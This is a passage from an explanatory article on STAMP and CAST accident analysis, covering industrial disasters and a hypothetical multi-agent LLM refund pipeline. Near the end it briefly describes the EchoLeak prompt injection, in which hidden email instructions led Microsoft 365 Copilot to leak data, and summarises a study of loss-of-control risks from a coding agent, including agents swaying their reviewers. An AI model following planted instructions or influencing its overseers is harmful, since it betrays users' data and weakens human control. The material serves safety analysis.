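| Instructions from above | The controller receives a wrong or incomplete order | In Iraq, the fighter pilots' list of aircraft that needed an older radio mode omitted the Army helicopters |
| Control algorithm | The procedure is wrong or out of date | The startup instructions at Moerdijk omitted the nitrogen flow |
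| Process model | The controller's beliefs do not match reality | The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* believed the doors were shut and ordered the ship to leave |
| Sensors and feedback | Information is wrong, missing or late | In an Air Force system, a light showed that a relief valve had power, not that it had opened |
| Actuator | A correct command has no effect | The same valve stayed shut, the operator did not open the backup, and an explosion followed |
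| Controlled process | The process behaves in a way nobody planned for | The catalyst at Moerdijk reacted with a liquid that staff considered harmless |
| Other controllers | Two controllers give conflicting orders | Over Germany in 2002, two aircraft collided after an onboard system and a ground controller gave conflicting advice |

In the actuator and process rows, the controller may have given the right command. STAMP therefore also covers accidents that happen despite a safe command.

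### Why the operators raised the heat

The operators at Moerdijk began circulating ethylbenzene at 20:15 and heating it at 20:56. At about 21:00 the flow to the second reactor became unstable, and the panel operator noticed that the temperature was rising too slowly. At 21:28 the operator increased the heating. The gas route closed at 22:16. A temperature alarm sounded at 22:48, and the explosions followed within half a minute.

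Leveson asks what the operators believed, whereas someone looking for one bad step might well choose the one at 21:28. Like the plant's designers, the operators thought ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst, so they considered a runaway reaction impossible. They expected alarms and pressure fluctuations during a startup. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and the sensors missed the hot spots. Under this process model, the unit was just slow to warm up, so adding more heat was reasonable.

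Their working conditions made the mistake harder to notice. The unit started up with new catalyst only once every three or four years, and neither the panel operator nor the team leader had done it before. The control system was set up for normal production, so they had to coordinate several interacting flows by hand. Shell trained operators to stabilise, slow down or stop a process that exceeded its limits, and these operators did not do so. But according to Leveson, their work instructions omitted the critical limits or gave wrong ones.

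### The controls above them

Leveson distinguishes three levels of cause. The lowest level is what happened, such as the rise in pressure. The middle level is who or what caused it and how, including the operator's decision to add heat and the shortage of sensors. The highest level is why the controls allowed those conditions to arise. Events at the lowest level are usually unique to one accident, but a weak control at the highest level can contribute to many different accidents, so fixing it should have the widest benefit.

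The explanation for the Moerdijk explosions goes back almost four decades. In *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, the Dutch engineering society KIVI traces the belief that ethylbenzene was safe to a 1977 test with the catalyst then in use. Shell later changed the plant and the catalyst but did not repeat the test. Shell's safety engineer Marion den Hollander explained in a talk, summarised in KIVI's *Boom what happened*, that the company's testing programme for runaway reactions had left out the combination of ethylbenzene and the catalyst because everyone considered ethylbenzene inert.

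Shell also had earlier warnings. Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*, a consultancy's summary of the official findings, mentions a runaway reaction at Moerdijk in 1999 and an incident at a joint venture in Nanhai, China, in 2010. Neither led Shell to rethink the danger enough.

Management controls were weak in other ways. A safety report from 2000 required experienced operators for startups, but managers assigned people without that experience. Operators wrote the startup instructions themselves, and no safety expert reviewed them. Above the company, Dutch regulators relied on Shell to identify its own shortcomings. According to Leveson, their annual inspections mostly confirmed that the right procedures existed on paper, and inspectors missed departures from Shell's own safety system.

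Safety researchers call this drift. Controls that were adequate when designed become inadequate as the system changes or as people respond to pressure to save time and money. No single decision has to look dangerous. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed at least 2,000 people in 1984, managers had turned off a refrigeration unit to save money. The stored chemical became warmer, so they raised the alarm threshold from 11 to 20 degrees Celsius. They also cut maintenance staff and stopped recording tank temperatures.

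Leveson concludes that if a worker had not made the mistake that released the gas, something else would have caused an accident. Nobody can check this directly, but a similar leak the year before makes it plausible. Because of drift, the trace of a single run may also contain an outdated document or a weak check without recording how either came to be there.

### Blame and explanation

Leveson writes that "blame is the enemy of safety", mainly because an investigator who wants a culprit may stop after finding one, and people who fear punishment may withhold information. She also regards blame as a legal or moral concept of little use for choosing repairs. After the Cali crash, a jury held American Airlines 75% responsible and divided the rest between two companies that supplied the navigation system and its data. That verdict helped decide who should pay, but not how to prevent another crash.

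In the Netherlands, the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) investigates causes separately from the question of guilt, as it states in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015). A court later ruled on Shell's liability and ordered the company to pay 2.5 million euros for failing to prevent the explosion and for breaking emissions limits, according to Meijer's *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine* (2019).

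Although STAMP avoids blame, the controllers in its models still have responsibilities, the authority to carry them out and a duty to account for the results.

### STAMP, STPA and CAST

STAMP is a theory of how accidents happen and doesn't prescribe steps for analyzing them. Engineers use two main methods based on it. They use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards in advance. They define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which those actions could occur. They use CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) to investigate an accident that has happened, starting with the physical events and moving up through the control structure. A company could apply STPA to a refund pipeline before launch, and CAST after the pipeline paid a refund it should have refused.

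### Does STAMP leave out component failure?

Leveson's 2026 article presents STAMP as an extension of the older, failure-based view of accidents. Another of her papers describes accidents as "resulting not from component failures, but from inadequate control", which suggests that STAMP excludes component failures as causes, but the same paper includes failed components among the things that controls must deal with.

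In STAMP, a valve that corrodes and bursts is still a cause of the accident, but the analyst must also ask why maintenance did not catch the corrosion and why a single valve could cause so much damage. An event chain leaves these questions to the investigator's judgment, though a good investigator might ask them anyway. Leveson praises the Dutch Safety Board, for example, for going well beyond a list of failures, although it wrote its report from a failure point of view.

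### Is "inadequate control" true by definition?

A more serious objection is that STAMP may give every accident the same empty explanation. In her Moerdijk analysis, Leveson writes that "the root cause of all accidents is the same", namely that the control structure did not prevent the loss. On this view, no accident could count as evidence against the theory. Adequate controls would have prevented the reactor explosion, so the explosion proves that the controls were inadequate, and calling them inadequate only restates that the reactor exploded.

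STAMP still has some of the problems that Leveson finds in event chains. After any accident, an analyst can think of a control that would have stopped it. "Shell should have retested the catalyst" is as easy to say in hindsight as "the operator should have turned down the heat", so hindsight may bias the analysis against managers instead of operators. The analyst also still has to choose where to stop. Leveson's analysis goes up to the Dutch regulators and notes their limited resources, but one could go on to ask who set their budget.

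Another problem is that the analyst's own idea of good control partly determines which controls count as inadequate. Leveson did not have access to Shell's internal organisation, so she inferred which part of the company was responsible for what. She argues that mistakes in these inferences would matter little because somebody should have had each responsibility, but deciding which responsibilities somebody should have had also depends on the analyst's idea of good control.

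The best reply is to concede that the general statement is true by definition and to judge STAMP by the specific findings it leads to. "The company went bankrupt because it could not pay its debts" explains very little, but an accountant can still find out which debts and why. An analyst can use the four conditions for control to make similarly specific findings. At Moerdijk, training had given the operators the goal of stopping when the process exceeded its limits. They had some means of slowing it down, though no emergency stop button. Their process model was wrong, and they could not observe the hot spots. Evidence could disprove each of these claims. If records showed that the operators knew about the reaction and could see the temperature rising out of control, Leveson's explanation of their decision would be wrong.

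Evidence of what managers knew beforehand can also limit hindsight bias. Shell had already seen a runaway reaction at Moerdijk in 1999, so criticizing it for not reconsidering the danger does not depend only on knowing what happened in 2014. The designers believed the reaction was impossible, so it is less clear that they had reason to install more temperature sensors.

The reply gives a way to tell a useful STAMP finding from an empty one, though the analyst must still judge where to stop and what good control requires. "The refund pipeline lacked adequate oversight" is an empty finding because it would be true after almost any failure. A more useful finding is "No agent or program compared the policy's expiry date with the date of the request," which a developer can check in the trace and the code.

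## How would a STAMP investigation of a failed pipeline proceed?

CAST gives an accident investigator a fixed order of work. The software consultant joelparkerhenderson, in *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, summarises Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) in five steps:

1. Assemble the facts: the boundary of the system, the loss, the hazard, the safety constraint, the events, and the equipment and safeguards closest to the loss.
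2. Model the control structure that existed at the time.
3. Analyse each controller, including why its action made sense to it.
4. Look for systemic factors, which are conditions that affected several controllers at once.
5. Recommend changes, make somebody responsible for each one, and check later whether it worked.

Investigators also write down questions as they go. Leveson considers finding the right questions an important task of any accident analysis method, and in her Moerdijk analysis she inserted questions wherever she could not get the information she needed. The refund run involves no real company, so some of the answers an investigator would get by asking have to be assumptions.

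### Assembling the facts

The loss is the 480 euros. The hazard is that the pipeline pays a refund the policy in force does not allow, which becomes a loss if the customer keeps the money. The safety constraint is therefore that the pipeline must make no payment the policy in force does not allow, and the refund run violated it. An investigator should also write down that customers must receive the refunds the company owes them, because otherwise a payment tool that refused every request would count as safe.

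The investigator must also decide where the system ends. A boundary around only the agents would leave out the people who decide what goes in the search index, so the analysis should include them.

The list of events should contain no conclusions or blame. It can include "The lookup agent returned the policy with the 30-day limit" but not "The lookup agent should have returned the current policy." Leveson treats phrases such as "should have" and "could have" as signs of hindsight bias.

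The list also starts before the run. Suppose the engineers built the pipeline last autumn, when the index held only one refund policy. In January the company's refund manager cut the limit from 30 days to 14 and added the new policy to the index, but the old one stayed there. The run took place in May.

These earlier events suggest that the problem extends beyond the one payment in the trace. Since January, any customer who asked for a refund between 15 and 30 days after a purchase may have received money the company did not owe.

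At a chemical plant, the investigator would next examine the reactor and its safety devices. The nearest equivalent here is the payment tool, the part of the harness that moves money out of the company's account. Suppose the tool checks that the order exists and that the refund is no larger than the price. Both checks worked in the refund run, but neither tested whether the refund followed the policy.

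### The control structure

The table lists the controllers from the top down. The account, which is the controlled process, is at the bottom, below the payment tool.

| Controller | What it does | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Refund manager | Writes the policy and adds it to the index | Monthly refund totals |
| Engineers | Write the agents' instructions and maintain the index software and the payment tool | Error reports and test results |
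| Orchestrator | Delegates work and orders payments | The other agents' messages and payment confirmations |
| Lookup agent | Selects the policy that the others will use | Search results |
| Calculation agent | Sets the amount of the refund | The policy text and the order date |
| Reviewer | Approves or rejects the calculation | A summary of the calculation |
| Payment tool | Pays the customer | The order record and the bank's confirmation |

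The lookup agent is hard to classify because it supplies information but gives no orders. An analyst could instead draw it as a sensor, like the thermometer in a heating system. Either way, the structure has the same weakness. The refund manager sets the policy, but that decision reaches the payment tool only through a search engine and four language models.

### Why each controller acted as it did

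The table below starts with the controller closest to the loss. For the agents, the process model is what their input implied about the refund. Similarly, when *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) classifies errors in an agent's "understanding", it means flaws that people can observe in the agent's output or behaviour, and does not assume that the agent thinks like a person.

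| Controller | Responsibility | Unsafe control action | Process model | Feedback it lacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment tool | Carry out valid orders | Paid 480 euros | An order from the orchestrator is valid | Which policy the order relied on |
| Orchestrator | Order a payment once the reviewer approves | Ordered the payment | The reviewer has confirmed that the refund is due | What the reviewer had checked |
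| Reviewer | Check the arithmetic | Approved the refund | The policy in the summary applies | The policy's date |
| Calculation agent | Apply the policy to the order | Set the refund at 480 euros | The 30-day policy applies | The policy's date |
| Lookup agent | Find the refund policy | Returned the 30-day policy | The top search result is the company's policy | Whether a newer policy had replaced it |
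| Engineers | Build a pipeline that follows the policy | Did not add a check on policy dates | The index holds one refund policy | News that there were now two |
| Refund manager | Set and publish the policy | Left the old policy in the index | The pipeline uses the newest policy | Which policy each refund relied on |

The payment tool is ordinary code and ran as written. The reviewer used "approved" to report that the arithmetic was right, but the orchestrator took it as permission to pay. Both followed their instructions. Someone reading the messages could easily miss the problem because the same word appears in both places.

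Unlike the reviewer and the calculation agent, the lookup agent could have chosen either policy, because both were in the index. But the old one was a real company document about refunds, and the instructions referred to "the refund policy" as if there were only one. The engineers would need to find out why the old policy ranked first. Its wording may have been closer to that of the search.

The engineers' decision made sense at the time. The index held only one policy, so a date check would have caught nothing, and the pipeline would have passed any test they ran. The refund manager had published new policies for years, and human staff had always read and followed the latest announcement.

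The manager was also unlikely to hear about the mistake. Customers complain when a company wrongly refuses a refund, but few will report that they received 480 euros too much, so complaints would rarely reveal overpayments.

### Systemic factors

The handbook's systemic factors include communication and coordination, how a company stores and uses safety information, culture, economic pressure, and changes in the system or its surroundings. An investigator would find several of these in the refund run.

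The manager and the engineers communicated poorly. The manager assumed that the software would prefer the newest document, and the engineers assumed that anyone who published a new policy would withdraw the old one. Neither assumption was unreasonable, and nobody had a reason to mention either one.

The system had also changed since its launch. A useful idea in the handbook is to list the assumptions behind a design and keep checking them. One such assumption was that the index held one refund policy, and a daily count of refund policies would have shown in January that this was no longer true. If the company had done an STPA before the launch, the investigator would compare it with the accident to see whether the analysts had missed the scenario, whether they had found it but never put a control in place, or whether later changes to the system had made their work out of date.

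The company may also have had evidence that it did not use. Cutting the limit from 30 days to 14 should reduce the number of refunds. If the total stayed the same from January to May, the new rule was probably not reaching the pipeline. But the manager received only a monthly sum, with nothing to compare it with.

The investigator would have to check whether economic pressure contributed to the failure. The engineers may have cut the reviewer's input down to a summary because shorter inputs cost less to process, and lost the policy date as a result. If so, other checks that depend on summaries could have the same weakness.

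### Comparing the repairs

The analysis leads to three main recommendations. The refund manager should own the part of the index that holds refund policies, and withdraw the old version of a policy whenever a new one comes out. Each policy should carry its start and end dates, the agents should pass these on with the text, and the reviewer should reject any expired policy. Finally, the payment tool should enforce the time limit itself by taking the purchase date from the order database and refusing any refund outside the limit.

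Each change needs a check that it works. For the payment tool, an engineer could put an expired policy into a test copy of the index, ask for a refund on day 20 and see whether the tool pays it. The refund manager could also receive a weekly count of the payments the tool refused. A sudden rise would show that something upstream had gone wrong.

From the label "lookup agent, step 2", the developer knows where to look but must still choose a repair. A sensible developer would tell the lookup agent to return the newest policy, then test it on an index with several versions. All of these repairs would probably prevent an exact repeat of the refund run, but they differ in which other failures they would prevent.

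| Future failure | New instruction for the lookup agent | Owner for the index | Dates on each policy | Limit in the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company shortens the limit again | Usually prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it, if somebody updates the limit |
| A new, shorter limit never reaches the index | No effect | Prevents it | Prevents it only if the old policy has an end date | Prevents it, if somebody updates the limit |
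| A customer quotes an old policy and the calculation agent applies it | No effect | No effect | Prevents it only if the reviewer also rejects undated policies | Prevents it |
| The calculation agent misreads the purchase date | No effect | No effect | No effect | Prevents the overpayment |
| An old policy is stricter than the new one, so the pipeline refuses a refund that the company owes | Usually prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
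| A customer claims a refund but keeps the goods | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The new instruction works fairly well because, after most policy changes, the newest document would be in the index for the agent to find. Its entry in the table is "usually" because a language model may not follow an instruction every time.

The limit in the payment tool covers more mistakes, since it applies no matter which agent made them. It would even stop the variant of the refund run in which the calculation agent also puts the order's age at 10 days, where correcting the lookup alone might not help. But the tool checks only payment orders, and the pipeline sends none when it wrongly refuses a refund, so the limit does not protect the customer in that case.

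The limit also depends on the refund manager. If nobody updates the limit after the next policy change, the tool will enforce the old rule, and the original problem will recur in the tool. The tool therefore needs an owner as much as the index does, and ideally both would take the policy from the same source.

Real policies would make the work harder. Many companies accept late returns of faulty goods, and a tool that checked only the 14-day limit would block refunds that the company owed. The policy may also change between the purchase and the refund request. A program can find both versions if they are dated, but the manager must still decide which one applies.

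An investigator using CAST examines the payment tool even when the lookup agent looks like an obvious culprit, though an experienced engineer might think of the payment limit from the step label alone.

### Published CAST analyses of software and AI

There appears to be no published CAST study of a failed LLM pipeline. MIT PSAS, a research partnership at Leveson's university, keeps a list of STAMP publications. The list's entries from 2023 to January 2026 include CAST studies of a naval shipyard, a medical laboratory error and a helicopter accident, but none of an LLM pipeline. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for analysing single AI incidents and mentions fault trees and Ezell and colleagues' framework, but not CAST. Companies may have done such studies without publishing them.

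The helicopter study is a useful precedent for the refund run because its accident was also hypothetical, but the researchers based that accident closely on a real incident and examined a real manufacturer and regulator. In the refund run, even the company's organisation is an assumption, so the analysis can show how CAST works but is not evidence that the method finds the right causes.

#### Google's misnamed cities

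The closest published example in ordinary software comes from Google. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026), a talk at SREcon in March, compared CAST with a conventional root-cause analysis of the same incident. Google Maps had imported US Census data in which some names had an extra label, such as "Indianapolis city (balance)". Google published the data after it passed evaluation, and users noticed the odd names. Staff corrected some by hand before engineers rolled back the whole dataset.

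The root-cause analysis found two causes. The evaluation tool could not detect wrong city names, and the import policy did not specify which states the specialists should sample. Their sample missed the six states with misnamed cities. The proposed fixes included flagging unusual characters, checking prominent cities, blocking the publication of large datasets with naming problems, and setting up a team to review important ones.

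Barroso used CAST to ask what each group had believed. The import team thought its policy could catch any problem in the census data. Earlier datasets had been uniform, so a sample from a few states represented the rest well, but this was the team's first import of census data with city information. The engineers were slow to roll the data back because they did not think it was necessary. They were unsure how large the problem was, and responsibility was divided vaguely between them and the import team.

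The slow rollback is the clearest addition, because both root causes concern the period before publication and fixing them would not shorten the next incident. Barroso also found that datasets had grown over time and that their growth had weakened three controls: the evaluation, the evaluation tool and the response to incidents.

Barroso also points out that even if the specialists had found the misnamed cities, senior staff could have overruled them and published the data anyway. The root-cause account assumes that finding the errors would have stopped the data from passing. The test for a decisive error has the same problem.

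He is less fair when he describes root-cause analysis as "technical only" and as treating symptoms. In his own example, it led to a review team, a change to the import process and an automatic block on publication, all of which are controls in Leveson's sense. The slides include no figures on whether either set of changes prevented later incidents.

#### An algorithm that ranked patients

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) sorted 100 harmful or nearly harmful events from the public AI Incident Database into seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were deaths, injuries and property damage, and others involved people's freedom, income or benefits. They concluded that the losses and hazards were not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions and the remedies may be.

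They then applied all five steps of CAST to one incident. A health system used a machine-learning model to choose patients for an extra-care programme. The model gave each patient a risk score, and the hospitals automatically enrolled everyone above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. A later study found that the Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggested that the model was failing to select other Black patients who needed care.

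The immediate cause was the training data. The developers had trained the model to predict future costs from past insurance claims and treated cost as a measure of need. Some groups use fewer medical services than they need, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The natural repair, which Walsh and Schulker also recommend, is to train the model to predict something closer to health, such as the number of chronic conditions a patient has.

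The CAST analysis also showed why nobody had caught the problem. The administrators approved the model without knowing how it calculated its scores. The engineers knew how it worked but had limited knowledge of the medical and social context. Administrators, engineers and doctors all lacked regular information about the results of the model's decisions. Walsh and Schulker therefore recommend involving medical experts in the design and publishing anonymised results. Publishing the results could also expose a different mistake in a later model.

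The doctors could enrol patients themselves, but they trusted the model and showed a similar bias. So letting the model advise and the doctor decide would help only if the doctor did not share the model's bias. Similarly, a second reviewer in the refund run would add little protection if it received the same undated summary as the first.

The patient algorithm was a single predictive model surrounded by people, so the study is weak evidence of how well CAST would handle several agents that pass text to one another. It does show that CAST can be applied when the faulty component is a trained model rather than hand-written code.

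### Records that an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that investigators need after an incident with an AI agent: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Their framework describes a chain of causes and is not a form of STAMP, but a CAST investigator would need much of the same evidence.

A good trace covers most of the activity log, including the agents' inputs, outputs and tool calls. Ezell and colleagues also want logs from each component of the harness. In the refund run, these would show whether the policy's date was missing from the start or the harness removed it while preparing the reviewer's summary. The two cases look identical to the reviewer but need different repairs.

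The system documentation should include a change log for the models and the software around them. An investigator could use it to learn things that a trace does not record, such as when the reviewer began receiving summaries and what the engineers were trying to achieve.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping details of a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it. The trace of the refund run contains the search result, but perhaps not the other documents in the index or their ranking. Somebody may have deleted the old policy before the investigation, which would make the lookup agent's choice hard to understand.

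None of this explains why people made the decisions they did. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records to the list, including documented safeguards, lists of assumptions about risk, oversight arrangements, and the channels for approving decisions or reporting problems. For the refund run, these might show whether anyone was ever responsible for withdrawing old policies. If they don't, the investigator has to interview the refund manager and the engineers.

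Records of how a failure was discovered also matter. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. An accountant's email asking why refunds had not fallen since January would be valuable evidence, but it would not appear in any trace.

Much of this evidence can disappear quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. A company that discovered the January mistake in a year-end audit could find most of the traces gone unless it had kept its own copies. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as in financial decisions. They also recognise the risk to privacy, since these logs can contain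 personal information about customers.

Outside investigators have even less information. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. The agent's reasoning text might help settle this, although it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

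If the company has kept the exact model version, settings and inputs, an investigator can also test part of the explanation. The CAST analysis of the refund run assumes that the reviewer approved the payment because it lacked the policy's date and had instructions to check only the arithmetic. The investigator could add the date to the summary and rerun the reviewer, perhaps 20 times, then add an instruction to check that the policy is in force and repeat the test. If the reviewer still approved the refund in most runs with both changes, putting dates on policies would not be enough, and the company would have to rely on the payment tool.

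## How far can a STAMP analysis be trusted, and what does it cost?

The CAST analysis of the refund run led to sensible repairs, but a second analyst might have drawn the control structure differently and recommended something else. Researchers have compared STAMP methods with older ones on the same plant or accident, and have checked whether people using the same method reach the same answer. Few such studies exist, and almost none involve AI.

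### The fertilizer plant

A 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, described in Leveson's 2026 article, compared STPA with HAZOP (hazard and operability study), the usual method in the chemical industry. A HAZOP team goes through a plant section by section and asks what would happen if a condition such as flow or pressure departed from its intended value. A qualified HAZOP team examined a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions, mostly about alarms, interlocks, control actions and procedures. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because the team had missed the requirement that the valve supplying seal gas shut off whenever another unit, the methanator, tripped.

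An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from before the plant started up. It identified the causes of the incident and the corrective actions the plant had needed. The STPA team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team and took less than half the time. Both teams included experts with over ten years' experience in their team's method.

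STPA and HAZOP both found physical problems such as a blocked valve, but HAZOP did worse on missing software logic, missing feedback, and conflicts between automatic and human commands. This is encouraging for using STPA on a refund pipeline, which consists largely of logic and feedback.

Leveson calls this the most scientific comparison with HAZOP, but she created STAMP and so isn't a neutral judge. The choice of plant is a bigger problem, because the plant had already had an incident that HAZOP failed to predict. On that incident, STPA could only match or beat HAZOP. A fairer trial would use plants chosen before anyone knew what would go wrong, including some where HAZOP had prevented an accident. Leveson also doesn't say how many recommendations the STPA team made, so a reader can't tell how many would have wasted money.

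She agrees that the evidence is thin, but complains that published comparisons often set HAZOP experts against STPA beginners on very simple examples. She asks for more trials.

### Do analysts using CAST agree?

The fertilizer study had one team per method, so it cannot show whether another STPA team would have found the same flaw. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) addresses this question for CAST. Thirty safety practitioners used CAST and two other methods to analyse a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an automated Uber test car hit a pedestrian. They repeated all three analyses four weeks later. The other methods were AcciMap, which arranges contributing factors on levels from equipment up to government and draws links between them, and AcciNet, which attaches the factors to the tasks that people and machines were performing.

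The researchers compared the second analyses of ten experienced participants, pair by pair. On a scale where 0 means no relationship, 0.8 a strong correlation and 1 perfect agreement, the median for a pair of analysts was 0.49 with CAST, 0.34 with AcciNet and 0.31 with AcciMap. Two CAST analyses by the same person correlated at only 0.47 on average.

A real investigation would be harder than this exercise, which gave participants a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors. They only had to match each factor to a control or feedback link and classify what had gone wrong. The researchers accept that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own control structures. But only two of the 30 rated their knowledge of CAST as medium or high, so experts might agree more. CAST's lead over AcciMap may also be partly due to the exercise, because AcciMap users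 had to place 37 factors and work out how they were connected.

*Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compares four complete analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, rather than results from a classroom exercise. The two STAMP studies shared 65% of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap studies shared 38%. A STAMP study and an AcciMap study shared as little as 8%. Part of that gap may exist because the two methods describe causes in different terms, but the choice of method clearly has a large effect on the list of causes.

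Agreement also doesn't make an analysis right. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021), in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis. CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet all performed similarly and moderately well, but the researchers judged the results unsatisfactory.

Other comparisons are weaker evidence. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) judged eight methods on the Uber crash against theoretical and practical criteria. It recommended AcciMap for investigating British road collisions, but did not measure which method finds the right causes. A guide based on the same crash, the RAC Foundation's *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, includes both a CAST analysis and one using HFACS, which sorts human errors and the conditions behind them into fixed categories.

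*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA with three other methods for finding hazards in advance, using a hypothetical workplace. STPA came closest to a benchmark analysis. But a different person applied each method, so the result may be due to the analyst's skill as much as to the method.

### When two analysts draw different structures

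These results support the most common objection to STAMP, that the answer depends on who does the analysis. One reply is that the diagram matters less than the repairs it leads to. For example, the repairs for the refund run are the same whether the lookup agent counts as a controller or a sensor. But in a conference version of their comparison of the *Sewol* studies, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2017) found that the recommendations also reflected each analyst's focus and knowledge.

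Another reply is to combine several analyses. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method, Net-HARMS, and found that individuals did poorly but their pooled results were significantly closer to an expert's. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns against relying on this, because pooling unreliable analyses collects their false alarms along with their correct findings. A company could reduce that risk by having the analysts discuss each finding before keeping it, but this would add to the cost.

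Step-level blame has the same weakness, as the disagreements among expert annotators showed. The studies use different scales, so their results cannot show which method is more consistent.

### A trial on a coding agent

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues came closest to testing these methods on language-model agents, in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (June 2026). They modelled a generic AI developer that uses its own coding agent internally, and based it on public safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They assumed the company had safeguards such as monitoring, human code review and restricted permissions. They studied the risk that people might no longer be able to limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

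They used STPA, STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) and FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method). STECA belongs to the STAMP family, and analysts use it to find missing controllers, duties and feedback in a description of how a system is supposed to work. FRAM comes from a different tradition, and analysts use it to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident even when every control works as designed.

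| Method | What it found | What needed adapting |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Nobody named in public documents to carry out four control actions, including pausing a deployment and reporting incidents; somebody named who could expand a deployment, but nobody who could cut it back | Nothing |
| STPA | A command to stop the agent could come too late, because the decision procedure was slow or information arrived late | Nothing |
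| FRAM | Several controls could weaken together under the same pressures; a new model could make existing controls outdated overnight; the agent's explanation of its code could influence the people reviewing it | The assumption that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents |

STECA produced about 50 items. Carlucci and colleagues stress that a duty missing from public documents may still be assigned to someone inside a company. FRAM works best when analysts can watch how people do their jobs, but the analysts here had only documents. It also assumes that nothing in the system is deliberately working against the controls.

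Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts with the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards, and they describe their own results as "one defensible application of each method". They consider this variability normal for qualitative safety methods, which are meant to make the analyst's judgments visible so that others can check them. That is a fair defence when somebody does check the analysis, but it is less reassuring for a small team with one analyst and no reviewer.

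They also conclude that all three methods produced findings that would not have come from studying the model alone, which is plausible because the findings concern duties and procedures outside the model. But they did not ask an experienced engineer to read the same documents without the methods, so we cannot tell from the trial how much the methods added. They also have not confirmed that the hazards occur in a real company.

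It is therefore still unclear whether STAMP carries over to AI systems in general. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is less novel than many of its developers believe, and that lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl apply to it. One precedent it cites is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. Site reliability engineering combines technical safeguards with rules about who may delay a launch and when. This precedent is good evidence that software companies can adopt safety practices from other industries, but it does not test whether a STAMP analysis of an AI system finds the right causes.

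### Risk without probabilities

A STAMP analysis does not estimate how likely an accident is. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures. This definition gives a developer little help in choosing among ten recommendations when there is time for only three.

The reply is that the usual probabilities can be worse than none. Kroll and colleagues criticise multiplying the failure probabilities of separate components and then ignoring the risk because the product is small. In the refund run, suppose the lookup agent returns an old policy one time in ten, and the calculation agent and the reviewer would each miss an old policy one time in ten. Multiplying these probabilities gives one bad refund in 1,000. But if the harness removes the date before the calculation agent and the reviewer see the policy,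 neither can catch the mistake, and the true figure is closer to one in ten.

This is a reason not to multiply numbers as if the failures were independent, but better estimates are still possible. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because the public record has no data on how often they occur, and left the ranking to companies with access to incident histories. A company that runs a refund pipeline can do this fairly easily by adding up the payments since January that relied on the old policy and comparing the total with the cost of each repair.

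It may also decide to tolerate some losses. Site reliability engineers agree in advance how much failure is acceptable, whereas safety engineers try to avoid the defined losses altogether. Accepting some failure seems reasonable if the loss is an occasional overpayment of 480 euros, but not if it is an explosion.

### Where the analysis stops

In STPA, analysts consider four ways each control action can be unsafe, and up to four kinds of scenario for each of those. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios to examine. Their example has 16 scenarios per control action, so doubling the number of actions would only double the work, although they describe the growth as potentially exponential.

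The system's boundary is harder to set, because an analyst can always add another department or supplier. Carlucci and colleagues drew it at the edge of the company and limited their STPA model to three controllers: the safety team, the software engineers and the agent. A model this simple is quick to analyse but can hide the fault. If an analyst drew the refund pipeline's agents as a single box, the model would not show the misunderstanding over the reviewer's word "approved". A sensible compromise is to start with a simple structure and add detail only where a hazard seems to depend on it.

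CAST has less of this problem than STPA because its users have to explain one accident, not list everything that might happen.

### Missing controls in systems that work

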